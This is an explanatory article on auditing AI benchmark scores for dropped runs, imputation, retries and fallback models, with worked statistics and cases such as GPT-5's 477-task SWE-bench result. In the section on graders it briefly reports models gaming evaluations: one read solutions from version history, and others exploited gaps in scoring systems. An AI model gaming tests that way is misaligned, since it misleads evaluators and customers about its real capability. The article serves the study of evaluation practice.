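# Auditing Reported AI Benchmark Results for Silent Imputation and Excluded Runs

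## How a benchmark score is made and where runs can drop out

An AI benchmark is a set of test tasks and a rule for scoring a model's performance on them. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and customers use them to choose between products. Benchmarks also help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies. The published result is usually a single percentage that summarizes hundreds or thousands of separate attempts, some of which may have crashed, run out of time or ended in a refusal. Auditing a score means tracing it back to those attempts to establish which were counted and what, if anything, was substituted for the rest.

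In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer terminal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report released with the model, lists the software that ran the tasks, the time limit, the memory limit and the level of reasoning effort. Unusually, it also reports that in 20.9% of the attempts Fable 5 triggered a safety refusal and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the rest of the task.

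To recompute the 84.3%, a reader would need to know how many attempts there were and how each one ended. Anthropic states five attempts per task, 445 in all, for Opus 4.8 and for Claude Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards), but gives no count for Fable 5 itself. If every attempt either passes or fails, and every task had the same number of attempts, then five per task is the smallest number that yields both the pass and refusal percentages, with 375 passes and 93 refusals out of 445. A reader cannot calculate how many of those 93 ended in a pass, and so cannot work out how Fable 5 did on the 352 attempts that it finished alone.

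A *run* is one attempt by one model at one task, with its log and outcome. The *denominator* is the number of tasks or runs the publisher averages over, here probably 445. An *excluded run* is one that someone started or planned but that does not count toward the published score. *Imputation* means filling in a missing result with a value such as zero, an average or a model's prediction, and it is *silent imputation* when the publisher does not disclose it with the result. The handover to Opus 4.8 resembles imputation because another model's result replaces the one Fable 5 would have produced, but it is not silent, since Anthropic disclosed it.

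### From the task set to the trend line

Tasks can drop out before any model starts work, because some do not run properly. ProgramBench has 200 tasks in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form. Anthropic left out 34 because even the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests, leaving a denominator of 166. Sometimes the problem is the evaluator's own machines. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collates benchmarks, mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models.

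The next stage is the *harness*, the software that gives tasks to a model, supplies its tools, handles errors and records scores. According to Epoch AI, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has at least four reported scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) shows OpenAI's own figure of 88.0. Anthropic lists 83.4 with OpenAI's Codex harness and 83 from its own run with the mini-SWE-agent harness, while Harbor, which maintains the official leaderboard, got 81 with the same mini-SWE-agent harness.

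Most of the ways to lose a run also arise at this stage. Anthropic switched to mini-SWE-agent because its previous harness produced 2.7 times as many timeouts at one effort setting. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosting companies. Some requests were rejected because of rate limits or timed out after ten minutes, and some answers came back empty or were cut off at a lower length limit than the company advertised. Some models repeated part of an answer until they reached the limit. When a company's limit was too low for a model to complete the test, Epoch AI dropped that company from the comparison.

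What happens to such a run depends on the evaluator, so the same rate-limit error can count as a wrong answer in one table and not appear in another. In that experiment, Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and counted it as a failure if the errors continued. For its public benchmarking hub, it clears errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows up to 30 retries. Staff at the firm, which publishes a widely cited ranking, then review the remaining failures by hand and withhold results compromised by persistent errors.

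A run that finishes still has to pass a grader, which may be a test suite, a pattern-matching script or a second language model. At this stage an evaluator may flag a run as cheating and throw it out. There are good reasons to do so. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder, that read solutions out of the version history in an apparently misconfigured SWE-bench environment. But the rule would affect some models more than others, and could remove half of one model's runs and almost none of another's. The security startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios,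 and models may well do this less often on ordinary benchmarks.

The outcomes are then averaged into a score, and the denominator may or may not change when runs are missing. For one of its tests, Artificial Analysis fixes the denominator in advance at 500 attempts per model (100 tasks, five times each). In another, it scores tasks that end in an error as zero.

Results tables combine scores from several sources. Anthropic takes most of its competitors' figures from their own reports or from public leaderboards, and Epoch AI lists its own runs beside external ones on its hub. Sometimes a label is the only sign of special handling. In the ranking reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 is one point behind the leader and labeled "max with fallback". Tables also change after publication. Anthropic corrected one score in its *System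 Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7% to 70.6% within days, so an auditor should note which version of a document a figure comes from.

Whole rows and columns can be missing too. A developer may test several versions of a model, called *variants*, and publish only one, or run a benchmark and leave it out of the announcement. *Selective reporting* means choosing which results to publish after seeing them. A missing result does not prove selective reporting. For example, Anthropic gives no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 and explains that the safety filters block that kind of task. Developers often give no such explanation for launch charts. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi calls the benchmark graphs that OpenAI released with GPT-6.2 "as always somewhat selected".

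The last step is the trend line, or *benchmark series*, which shows scores on one measure for successive models. It includes any gaps from the earlier steps and can add more, because benchmarks change version and not every older model is run on the new tests. In June, Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported a score of 42.0% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with different tasks, a different harness and a higher effort setting. On a chart without the version numbers, Fable 5 would wrongly appear to have become much worse.

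### Single attempts and the best of several

A score also depends on how an evaluator combines repeated runs of the same task. Single-attempt scoring, usually written pass@1, counts each run once, so repeats only make the average steadier. Best-of-several scoring, or pass@k, credits a task if at least one of k runs succeeds. A stricter measure, pass^k, credits a task only if all k runs succeed. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the expected values are p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k, respectively. With p = 0.5 and k = 4, these are 50%, 94% and 6%.

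The gap between single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores on a real benchmark depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* cites OpenAI's figures showing that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four on SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering. If every task had been equally hard for the model, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%. Its failures must therefore be concentrated on certain tasks that it fails repeatedly.

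Best-of-several scoring also makes lost runs harder to notice. If one of four runs crashes and another passes, the task counts as solved and the crash has no effect on the score. If the other three fail, the model has had three attempts while other models had four.

### The standard error of a score

Even with no run missing, a second set of runs would give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much scores vary between such sets. For a proportion p from n independent runs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Fable 5 scored 84.3% over 445 runs, so its standard error is 1.7 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 81% to 88%. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7% on the same benchmark, less than one standard error lower.

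The formula is too optimistic when runs share a task, because five runs on one task are not five independent pieces of evidence. Suppose that a benchmark has T tasks, which stand for a wider class of similar work, with k runs on each. Then

SE² = B/T + W/(Tk)

where B is the variance of the success rate from task to task and W the average variance between runs of the same task. More repeats shrink only the second term. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show how much this can matter. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 990 runs, it puts the standard error at 1.6 to 2 points, about what the simple formula gives. On Terminal-Bench-Science, with 700 runs over 70 tasks, the simple formula gives 1.9 points, but Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5. Two-thirds of those tasks are ones that a given model solves either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen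 to be in the set.

Neither formula accounts for missing runs or differing conditions. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Gian Segato tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of memory and processing power. Scores differed by 6 points between the most and least generous setups, on top of the standard error. He advises scepticism towards leads of under 3 points until the setups are known to match.

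### Why a run is missing

Whether missing runs distort a score depends on why they are missing, and statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Data are *missing completely at random* if the loss has nothing to do with the model, the task or the result. Runs lost because a hosting company rejected requests at a busy moment come close to this, provided the evaluator sends the questions in random order. The remaining runs are then a smaller but still representative sample.

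Data are *missing at random given what is observed* if whether a run is lost depends on recorded information but, after accounting for that information, not on the run's result. Suppose crashes mostly affect tasks that need a lot of memory, but among tasks with similar memory needs, runs that would have passed are as likely to crash as runs that would have failed. The plain average of the surviving runs then gives too much weight to tasks that need little memory. The Terminal-Bench maintainers publish recommended memory for each task, so an analyst could correct this by grouping tasks by memory needs and weighting the groups properly.

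Data are *missing not at random* if the loss is still related to the result itself after such corrections. For example, a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to keep writing until it reaches the length limit, so an evaluator who excludes the cut-off answer is likely excluding a failure.

Lost runs are easy to misclassify. When Segato's team first saw up to 6% of tasks fail from errors in the computing cluster, most of the errors looked unrelated to the model's ability. The team then tripled the memory allowance. Crashes fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate did not change by more than noise, and the data showed that most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Excluding them as bad luck would have inflated the model's score. Above that allowance, crashes fell by another 1.6 points and successes rose by almost 4, because the model could now use methods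 that it couldn't use before. The team learned all this only by running the tasks again. Logs of the original runs would not have been enough, because distinguishing the second kind of missingness from the third requires the missing outcomes.

### Three questions for an audit

An auditor can ask whether the publisher disclosed how it handled missing runs, whether the handling changed the result, and whether anyone chose it to change the result. The answers are independent, so a publisher may disclose a rule that shifts a ranking or leave undisclosed one that has no effect.

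Published material can often answer the question about disclosure. The rule is in the report or its footnotes, or it is not.

The effect on the result is harder to check, because this usually requires the outcome of each run. Some benchmarks make these outcomes public. Harbor, for example, hosts public logs for Terminal-Bench with results for each task and model and labels for errors such as timeouts. For other benchmarks, outsiders must rely on what the publisher reports. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it stated that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised and that the model still led its predecessor when those problems were excluded. In the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, ddxgz objects that Anthropic did not name the flagged problems. Anthropic had partly disclosed how it handled them, but outsiders could not check its claim about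 the effect.

An auditor can seldom determine intent from published material. A test environment may contain the solutions through carelessness or by design, and the score looks the same either way. The auditor would need internal records of who knew what before publication to tell which it was.

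## What dropping or filling in missing runs does to a score

An evaluator who has lost some runs and cannot repeat them can average over the runs that finished, count the lost ones as failures, or substitute another value for them. Each option is defensible in some setting, and the choice can decide which of two models scores higher.

Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Model A finishes all of them and passes 60, so it scores 60% under any rule for handling missing runs. Model B finishes 80 and passes 52, and its other 20 runs have no result. Let N be the number of planned runs, m the number that finished and s the number that passed, so Model B has N = 100, m = 80 and s = 52.

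| Rule | Formula | Model B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case score: average only the finished runs | s/m | 65% | B |
| Zero-fill: count missing runs as failures | s/N | 52% | A |
| Mean-fill: give each missing run the average of the finished ones | (s + (N − m) × s/m)/N = s/m | 65% | B |
| Best case: count missing runs as passes | (s + N − m)/N | 72% | B |

Zero-fill also gives the worst case for B, which is 52% on all 100 tasks. The best case, in which B passes all 20 missing runs, is 72%. A's 60% falls between these *bounds*. B would tie A by passing 8 of the 20, or 40%, which is well below its 65% on the tasks it finished. So the order of the two models depends on how much harder the missing tasks were for B, and readers can't tell that from the score.

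Let p be B's pass rate on the runs that finished and q the pass rate it would have had on the missing ones. The complete-case score is too high by (p − q)(N − m)/N, and the zero-fill score is too low by q(N − m)/N. If B would have passed 20% of the missing runs, its full score would be 56%, so the complete-case score is 9 points too high and the zero-fill score is 4 points too low. If the missing tasks were as hard as the others, the complete-case score is right and the zero-fill score is 13 points too low. The complete-case score is closer to the full score whenever q is more than half of p, which is 32.5% here.

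An outsider can also use the bounds to check a ranking quickly. If the leader's zero-fill score is higher than the other model's best case, the order stays the same however the missing runs are filled in. If A had passed 75 tasks, its lead would have been safe, because B cannot score above 72%. The distance between the bounds equals the share of runs that are missing, so a larger benchmark with the same share missing has equally wide bounds.

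### The standard error after filling in

Mean-fill gives B the same 65% as the complete-case score but makes it look more precise than it is. With 80 finished runs, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/80), or 5.3 percentage points. If an evaluator fills in the other 20 and uses 100 as the sample size, it falls to 4.8. If the evaluator calculates it from the filled-in table itself, it falls to 4.3, because 20 of the entries equal the average and reduce the variance. When m of N runs finish, the first mistake multiplies the standard error by √(m/N) and the second by m/N, so with half the runs missing, the second would halve it. *Multiple imputation*, the usual statistical remedy, fills each gap several times with random draws and adds the spread between the versions to the standard error, but it still requires an assumption about how the missing runs would have gone.

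Even a correct standard error covers only sampling error among the runs that finished. B's usual 95% interval is about 55% to 75%. To allow for the missing runs too, an analyst can widen the bounds by the sampling error at each end, which gives roughly 42% to 81%. A's interval is about 50% to 70%, so a benchmark of 100 tasks could not have distinguished these two models even if every run had finished.

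### When a low score is the riskier mistake

Zero-fill, which counts lost runs as failures, can never raise a score. Developers who apply it to their own coding model are being cautious, since customers should get at least the advertised performance. Developers who apply it to a competitor's model are not. If A's developer publishes the comparison and scores B's lost runs as failures, A gains a lead of eight points.

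In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score is reassuring. Suppose a developer has committed to adding safeguards to any model that passes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. With zero-fill, B scores 52% and doesn't need them. But if B would have passed half of the missing runs, its real score is 62%, and the developer has released it without safeguards that its own policy requires. The cautious rule here is the best case, which counts every missing run as a pass. B then scores 72%, and the developer has to add the safeguards or rerun the 20 missing tasks. This rule becomes useless when too many runs are missing. A model that lost half its runs and passed only a fifth of the others would also reach 60%, which is a reason to repeat the test but little evidence of danger.

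When a model refuses a hacking task, its safeguards have worked on that occasion, but the refusal doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got around them. An evaluator who scores refusals as failed attempts therefore understates the model's capability.

Other safety benchmarks count safe behavior, such as refusing a harmful request, as a pass. A high score on these benchmarks is reassuring, so counting missing runs as failures is again cautious. An auditor therefore has to check what a pass means before judging whether a rule for missing runs is cautious.

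Filling in missing results can also improve a method's score on one measure and worsen it on another in the same study. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Cairns and Prendergast that replaced undefined confidence intervals with the widest interval possible. This raised the share of intervals that contained the true value, which counts in a method's favor, but also widened the intervals, which counts against it.

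### Dropping tasks for every model

Another option is to compare the two models only on the 80 tasks that both finished, which looks fairer because both face the same tasks. Suppose that A passed 56 of those 80 and 4 of the 20 that B lost. A then leads 70% to 65% on the shared tasks, although its complete-case score of 60% was lower than B's 65%. The lost tasks were hard, so leaving them out had raised B's complete-case score.

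The general version of this argument comes from statisticians who compare methods of data analysis, which often fail to produce an answer for some data sets. In *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies*, Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) imagine one method that fails on a fifth of the data sets and averages 85% accuracy on the rest. A second method never fails and averages 72% overall, but 85% on the data sets the first could handle. Comparing 85% with 72% makes the second method look worse, even though it is just as accurate where both give an answer and is the only one to give an answer for the rest. Dropping the data sets where the first method failed gives both methods 85%. But the second method's score then depends on when the first one fails, and Wünsch and colleagues see no reason why anyone choosing a method should care about that.

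Pawel and colleagues show that dropping failed runs can reverse the verdict on a method. They reanalyzed a simulation by Carter and colleagues (2019) that compared seven ways of combining published studies when journals favor positive results. In one condition there was no real effect, so a method should have reported one about 5% of the time. The standard method, which never failed, did so in about 2% of the 1,000 repetitions. Two of the other methods failed in 77% of the repetitions. When Pawel and colleagues dropped every repetition in which any method had failed, only 21% were left, and the standard method's false-alarm rate rose to about 7%, which made it look too lax instead of too cautious. The two failing methods need statistically significant findings to work with, so the remaining repetitions were mostly those in which chance had produced misleading significant findings.

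If a leaderboard scores models only on the tasks that every model finished, adding one crash-prone model can change the scores of models that never crashed, and possibly their ranking.

In statistics, very few failures can change how methods rank. In the first of two example studies, Wünsch and colleagues compared five ways of estimating an odds ratio, which measures how strongly an exposure and an outcome go together. They simulated 100,000 data sets of 50 people in each of four scenarios. Three of the five methods break down when nobody in the data has a particular combination of exposure and outcome, which happened in between 0.01% and 12% of data sets, depending on the scenario. Methods moved by up to three ranks depending on whether the researchers dropped those data sets only for the failing methods or for all five. The rankings differed even when just over 1% of data sets were affected.

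Pass rates are less fragile than odds ratios. An estimated odds ratio can be far off on a single data set, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Woolf's method, one of the five, had a very good average because its estimates were slightly too low on ordinary data sets and much too high on the problem ones. An AI run counts as 0 or 1, so if 1% of runs are missing, filling them in can change the score by at most one percentage point. That still matters when models' scores are very close, as they often are near the top of a leaderboard.

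### How far the rule moves a ranking

*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) compares how much four of the choices an evaluator makes, including the rule for missing results, affect a benchmark's ranking. The study took a finished benchmark of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients, tested on 18 data sets. It recalculated the ranking for all 288 combinations of nine selections of data sets, two performance measures, four ways of aggregating results across data sets and four rules for missing results.

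Each method was trained and tested repeatedly on different parts of a data set, and some of those repeats failed, leaving gaps in the results. One rule filled each gap with the average of the successful repeats, and another with the score of random guessing. A third mixed the two, giving more weight to the guessing score as failures became more common. The original benchmark had used the average for methods that failed in up to a fifth of the repeats and the guessing score for those that failed more often.

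Across the 288 rankings, eight of the 13 methods came first at least once, and four more got as high as second. The remaining method, which ignores all information about individual patients, got as high as third. Ten of the 13 also came last or joint last at least once. An analyst could bring any of 11 methods to within one rank of its best position without trying all 288 combinations, by adjusting one choice after another and keeping whatever helped that method.

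The rule for missing results caused little of this movement. Nießl and colleagues give no percentage, but they mapped the rankings so that similar ones lie close together. Changing the performance measure or the data sets usually moved a ranking furthest on this map. Changing the aggregation method moved it less, and changing the rule for missing results generally moved it least. In some settings, switching that rule did not change the ranking.

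They also warn against generalizing from one benchmark in which many methods performed about equally well. For AI models, the size of the effect depends on how many runs are missing and how unevenly they are spread across models. The same rule can have little effect when every model loses 1% of its runs but a large effect when one model loses 20%.

If random guessing would pass none of the tasks, the mixture rule assigns each of Model B's missing runs 65% × (1 − 0.2) = 52%, and B scores 62.4%, still ahead of A. Under the threshold rule, B keeps its 65% because it has lost exactly a fifth of its runs, the most the rule allows, but one more crash would drop it to 51% or 52%. On questions with four options, random guessing gets 25% right, so zero-fill treats a crashed run as worse than a random answer.

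To compare language-processing systems when some have no result at all on a benchmark, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, propose using ranks instead of scores. For each benchmark, they consider every complete ranking that agrees with the known results. If system 1 beat system 2 and nobody tested system 3, then system 3 could be at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. System 1 is ahead of system 3 in two of these three rankings, so it gets two-thirds of a win over system 3. They add up these fractions over all benchmarks and rank the systems by their totals, which is called the *Borda count*.

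To test the method, they deleted random scores from four collections of language benchmarks and checked how much the rankings changed. Their method's rankings changed less than those from plain averaging. With 5% to 40% of scores missing, the correlation between the rankings with and without the deleted scores was more than 10 points higher for their method. The two methods also often ranked different systems first. The top system was the same in 52% of the trials on one collection, but in only 10% on another. Some of those trials had almost no scores left, however, so the results would probably differ less on a typical leaderboard.

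Random deletion is the mildest kind of missingness, but a developer may leave out a benchmark because the result was poor. The method of Himmi and colleagues offers little protection against such selective omission. It places an untested system, on average, in the middle of the ranking regardless of its other results, which helps weak models and hurts strong ones. Under plain averaging, a model gains by skipping any benchmark on which scores tend to be low. Forecasters face the same problem, and the software guide *Handling missing forecasts* advises checking which targets each model covers before averaging. Composite indices of AI models have their own methods for missing benchmarks, but these also assume something about the missing score.

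### Missing or undefined results

Filling in a missing result makes sense only if there is a true value to estimate, and Wünsch and colleagues argue that there usually isn't one after a method fails. They compare failure to events in medical trials that rule out a later measurement, such as a patient dying before the final blood pressure check. They therefore call such results undefined and write that "failure is the result we get". On this view, both dropping and filling in are usually wrong. They make an exception for time limits that the researchers set themselves, because a user with a single data set might have waited longer. In that case the result exists, and they suggest running the slow method on a random subset of data sets chosen in advance.

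Their second example study shows how hard it can be to tell what kind of failure has occurred. It compared two ways of calculating a 95% confidence interval for a prediction model's accuracy, repeating the test 1,000 times. The simpler method stopped with an error in 300 repetitions. In the other 700, its intervals contained the true value 54% of the time. Counting the 300 errors as misses lowered this to 38%.

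The researchers then traced the error to the software rather than the method. In those 300 repetitions, all 15 accuracy estimates used for the interval were identical, so the interval should have been a single point. The software function did not calculate it, but a few lines of simpler code could. All 300 single-point intervals were correct, so the method's real success rate was 68%, exactly the best-case bound.

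They found that the estimates were identical because the prediction model had learned nothing and was guessing. Such cases belong in the comparison only if the study is meant to cover them.

Pawel and colleagues point out that whether a true value exists can depend on what the researcher is studying. A statistical method may have a well-defined answer for a data set even though one program fails to find it. That failure is a missing value in a study of the method, but it is the result in a study of the program. AI evaluations raise the same problem when a run crashes in the harness. Someone who wants to know what the model can do should treat the result as missing and run the task again. A customer buying the model and harness together should count the crash as a failure, because it would have stopped them from completing the task too.

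A precedent for the second approach is a benchmark of nine automated machine-learning packages by Gijsbers and colleagues (2024), which Wünsch and colleagues discuss. Packages failed because of memory or time limits, features of the data, or bugs. The evaluators replaced each failed result with the result of a predictor that always gives the same answer. Penalizing bugs is reasonable there, since anyone who installs the package also gets its bugs. But in an AI evaluation, the harness often belongs to the evaluator, and the customer will use a different one.

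Many crashes have more than one cause. A model may run out of memory because the evaluator set a low limit or because the model used a wasteful method. In Segato's memory experiment at Anthropic, scoring crashes as zero would have been almost right for those that the first memory increase prevented, but too harsh for those that the later increase prevented. When an evaluator can't separate the two causes, reporting upper and lower bounds on the score is safer than filling in any single value.

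Unlike most statistical methods, AI models can also produce different results on a second attempt at the same task. This makes retries tempting, but they can hide dropped runs. Suppose a model passes 50% of its attempts at a task, fails 30% and crashes in the other 20%. If the harness restarts each crashed attempt until one finishes, the recorded pass rate is 50/80, or 62.5%. This is the same as the complete-case score, but no run appears to be missing. Restarting does no harm when the crashes come from errors such as a hosting company's rate limits. If the model causes its own crashes, each restart gives it an extra attempt that a more stable model doesn't get.

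### Testing the fallback that a user would choose

Most users try another method when one fails, so Wünsch and colleagues suggest scoring a pipeline with a rule such as "use the first method if it produces an answer, otherwise use the second". Every data set then has a real result as long as the fallback works. In their odds-ratio study, Woolf's method and its closest rival often swapped places when the researchers dropped data sets, but their order was the same in all four scenarios when the rival had a fallback.

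For Model B, a natural fallback is Model A. If A passes 4 of the 20 tasks that B lost, the pipeline scores 52 + 4 = 56%, and a customer would do better to use A from the start. Claude Fable 5's result on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Claude Opus 4.8 took over after refusals, is this kind of score. It fairly measures the product if customers get the same handover, but it doesn't measure Fable 5 alone. Wünsch and colleagues accept that limitation for pipelines in general. They also warn that fallbacks allow a new form of selective reporting, since an evaluator could try several and publish the best. They advise choosing the fallback in advance and disclosing every pipeline tested. For a crashed coding agent, the realistic fallback may be one restart, if the evaluator includes the extra time and cost.

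A fallback model weaker than the one under test does not help in a test for dangerous capabilities. If an older model took over a hacking task that the newer model refused, the score would measure the product with its protections, but the evaluator may need to know what the newer model could do without them.

### What a reader needs to recompute the score

Researchers often leave out basic facts about failures. Pawel and colleagues reviewed 482 simulation studies from four methodological journals and found that only 23% mentioned missing results. Only 19% gave their frequency and 14% reported how they had dealt with them, including ten studies that said there were none. Where the reviewers could identify how missing results were handled, the most common approach was to drop the failing method's result and keep the others, which can most easily make that method look better than it is. Four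 in five of those studies gave no clear reason for their choice.

A paper that doesn't mention missing results may not have had any, because researchers may not think to report that nothing failed. But Wünsch and colleagues note that published code often contains traces of failures that the article omits, such as commands that catch an error and let the program continue. An auditor can search an AI evaluation's code for the same commands if the code is available, as it was for 47% of the simulation studies.

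Undisclosed handling of failed runs can influence research for years. A 1996 simulation study, cited more than 8,000 times, supported the rule that a common type of medical analysis needs at least ten cases of the outcome for every variable. According to Pawel and colleagues, later research found that the study's results depended on how it handled data sets for which the calculation failed.

When researchers have no time to investigate each failure, Wünsch and colleagues recommend reporting each method's failure rate and two sets of scores, one that drops problem data sets only for the methods that failed on them and one that drops them for all methods. This is a small *sensitivity analysis*, in which the researcher recomputes the result under each reasonable way of handling the data. METR, an organization that tests frontier AI models, has similarly reported a result under three treatments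 of flagged runs.

For a benchmark scored as pass or fail, a reader needs only the numbers of runs planned, finished and passed for each model to calculate every score in the table for Models A and B. To compare the models on shared tasks or test a fallback, the reader also needs the outcome of each task.

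## Documented cases of runs and tasks left out of a score

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding tasks, each built from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it has not seen. Some evaluators average over fewer than 500 tasks. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's documentation of its own version of the test, reports that Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 and that Epoch uses 484.

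### GPT-5's missing 23 tasks

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a coding score of 74.9%, which it called state of the art. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives this figure in its opening without a caveat. Under a chart further down, OpenAI explains that it omitted 23 problems whose solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure, and it lists all 23 by name in a footnote to the full results. The main announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), mentions a fixed set of 477 tasks in a note under the coding chart but doesn't list the missing ones.

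GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357 passes. Over all 500 tasks, its score would be 71.5% if it failed the missing 23 (the zero-fill bound) and 76.1% if it passed them all. Claude Opus 4.1, released the same week, scored 74.5%, a figure that also appears in Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's published results. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's releases after Claude 3.7 Sonnet used all 500 tasks. GPT-5 would have had to pass about 15 of the missing 23 to match 74.5%, so which model was ahead could depend on those tasks.

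Five weeks later OpenAI fixed the problem. It wrote in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it had previously reported on 477 tasks because some would not run, and that it now reports on all 500. GPT-5 scored 72.8% in the new comparison, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*. That score is within the bounds but below Claude Opus 4.1's. If nothing else had changed, GPT-5 would have passed only about 7 of the 23 restored tasks, or 29%, compared with 75% of the others. But the new score may come from fresh runs, and results vary a little between runs, so the restored tasks may not account for the whole 2.1-point drop.

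Epoch AI argues that such exclusions hardly matter. It leaves out 16 tasks, typically because their tests need internet access or because the project version conflicts with other software that the task specifies. When Epoch removed those tasks from GPT-5 Mini's result on a public leaderboard, the score changed from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, a model that passed every other task and failed all 16 would score 3.2 points lower if they were counted. Epoch expects the real effect to be far smaller, because 11 of the 16 had each been solved in at least one run on that leaderboard.

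This is good evidence about GPT-5 Mini and Epoch's 16 tasks. It isn't conclusive for GPT-5, because OpenAI left out more tasks and exclusions can raise a stronger model's score more. If two models each pass half of the excluded tasks, but one passes 60% of the ordinary tasks and the other passes 75%, dropping the excluded tasks raises the first model's score slightly and the second's two and a half times as much.

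There is no sign that OpenAI excluded the 23 tasks to help GPT-5. It describes the other 477 as a fixed set for all its SWE-bench runs, and it had already used 477 tasks for o3 and o4-mini. The list suggests a technical cause, since 7 of the 23 tasks come from the plotting library matplotlib. Because OpenAI named the excluded tasks, anyone with another model's task-by-task results can compare that model with GPT-5 on the same 477.

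The caveat was easily lost when people quoted the score elsewhere. Neowin gave both 74.9% and 72.8% for GPT-5 in one article without explaining why they differ. It also reported 74.5% for GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's version of GPT-5 specialized for programming. That is 1.7 points better than GPT-5's 72.8% over the same 500 tasks, but it looks slightly worse next to the launch figure of 74.9%.

OpenAI later also compared scores based on different numbers of tasks. It wrote in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The first number is GPT-5's launch score on 477 tasks, and the second is a Claude score on all 500. Using GPT-5's score of 72.8% on all 500 tasks would make the rise 8.1 points instead of 6.0.

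Anthropic's exclusion could have changed the score less. The caption under the SWE-bench chart in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* gives no task count and refers readers to an appendix for setup details. Keenable lists the model's score as 63.7%. If that is an average over 489 tasks, the score over all 500 is between 62.3% and 64.5%.

### Scores that a single pass cannot produce

An auditor can also check whether a published percentage is arithmetically possible. The auditor multiplies the score by the number of runs, converts the whole numbers on either side of the result back into percentages, and checks whether either one rounds to the published score. Psychologists call this the GRIM test, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", and use it to find averages that a group of the stated size could not have produced.

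GPT-5's published score of 74.9% cannot come from a single run over 477 tasks, because solving 357 of them would give 74.8% and solving 358 would give 75.1%. It also cannot come from a single run over all 500 tasks, because the next possible score after 74.8% is 75.0%.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI averaged repeated runs. For example, two passes over the 477 tasks with 357 and 358 successes would average 74.9%. Other developers also do this. Keenable notes that Claude Opus 4.6's score of 81.42% is an average of 25 trials. Five of the seven SWE-bench Verified scores in OpenAI's results table fail the same check, which looks more like a routine practice than an error in one number.

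A copying error or a slightly different denominator could also produce an impossible score. For example, 358 out of 478 and 356 out of 475 both round to 74.9%. A denominator of 475 would mean that two more tasks had been dropped without a note. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the arithmetic cannot rule it out. A failed check is therefore a reason to ask how many runs went into the score, not evidence of misreporting.

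A score can also pass the check by chance. With 477 runs, just under half of all percentages with one decimal are possible, so an averaged score will pass about half the time. With 1,000 or more runs, every such percentage is possible, so the check is useless unless the publisher gives more decimals.

Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 Mini also fail the check. A single pass over 500 tasks cannot give 59.9%, and a single pass over 484 cannot give 59.8%. Both scores are possible if they are swapped, since 299 out of 500 is 59.8% and 290 out of 484 is 59.9%. Epoch may have swapped them by mistake, in which case leaving out the 16 tasks raised the score instead of lowering it. The leaderboard figure may also be an average. Either way, the difference is a tenth of a point, and Epoch's argument about GPT-5 Mini still holds.

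### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

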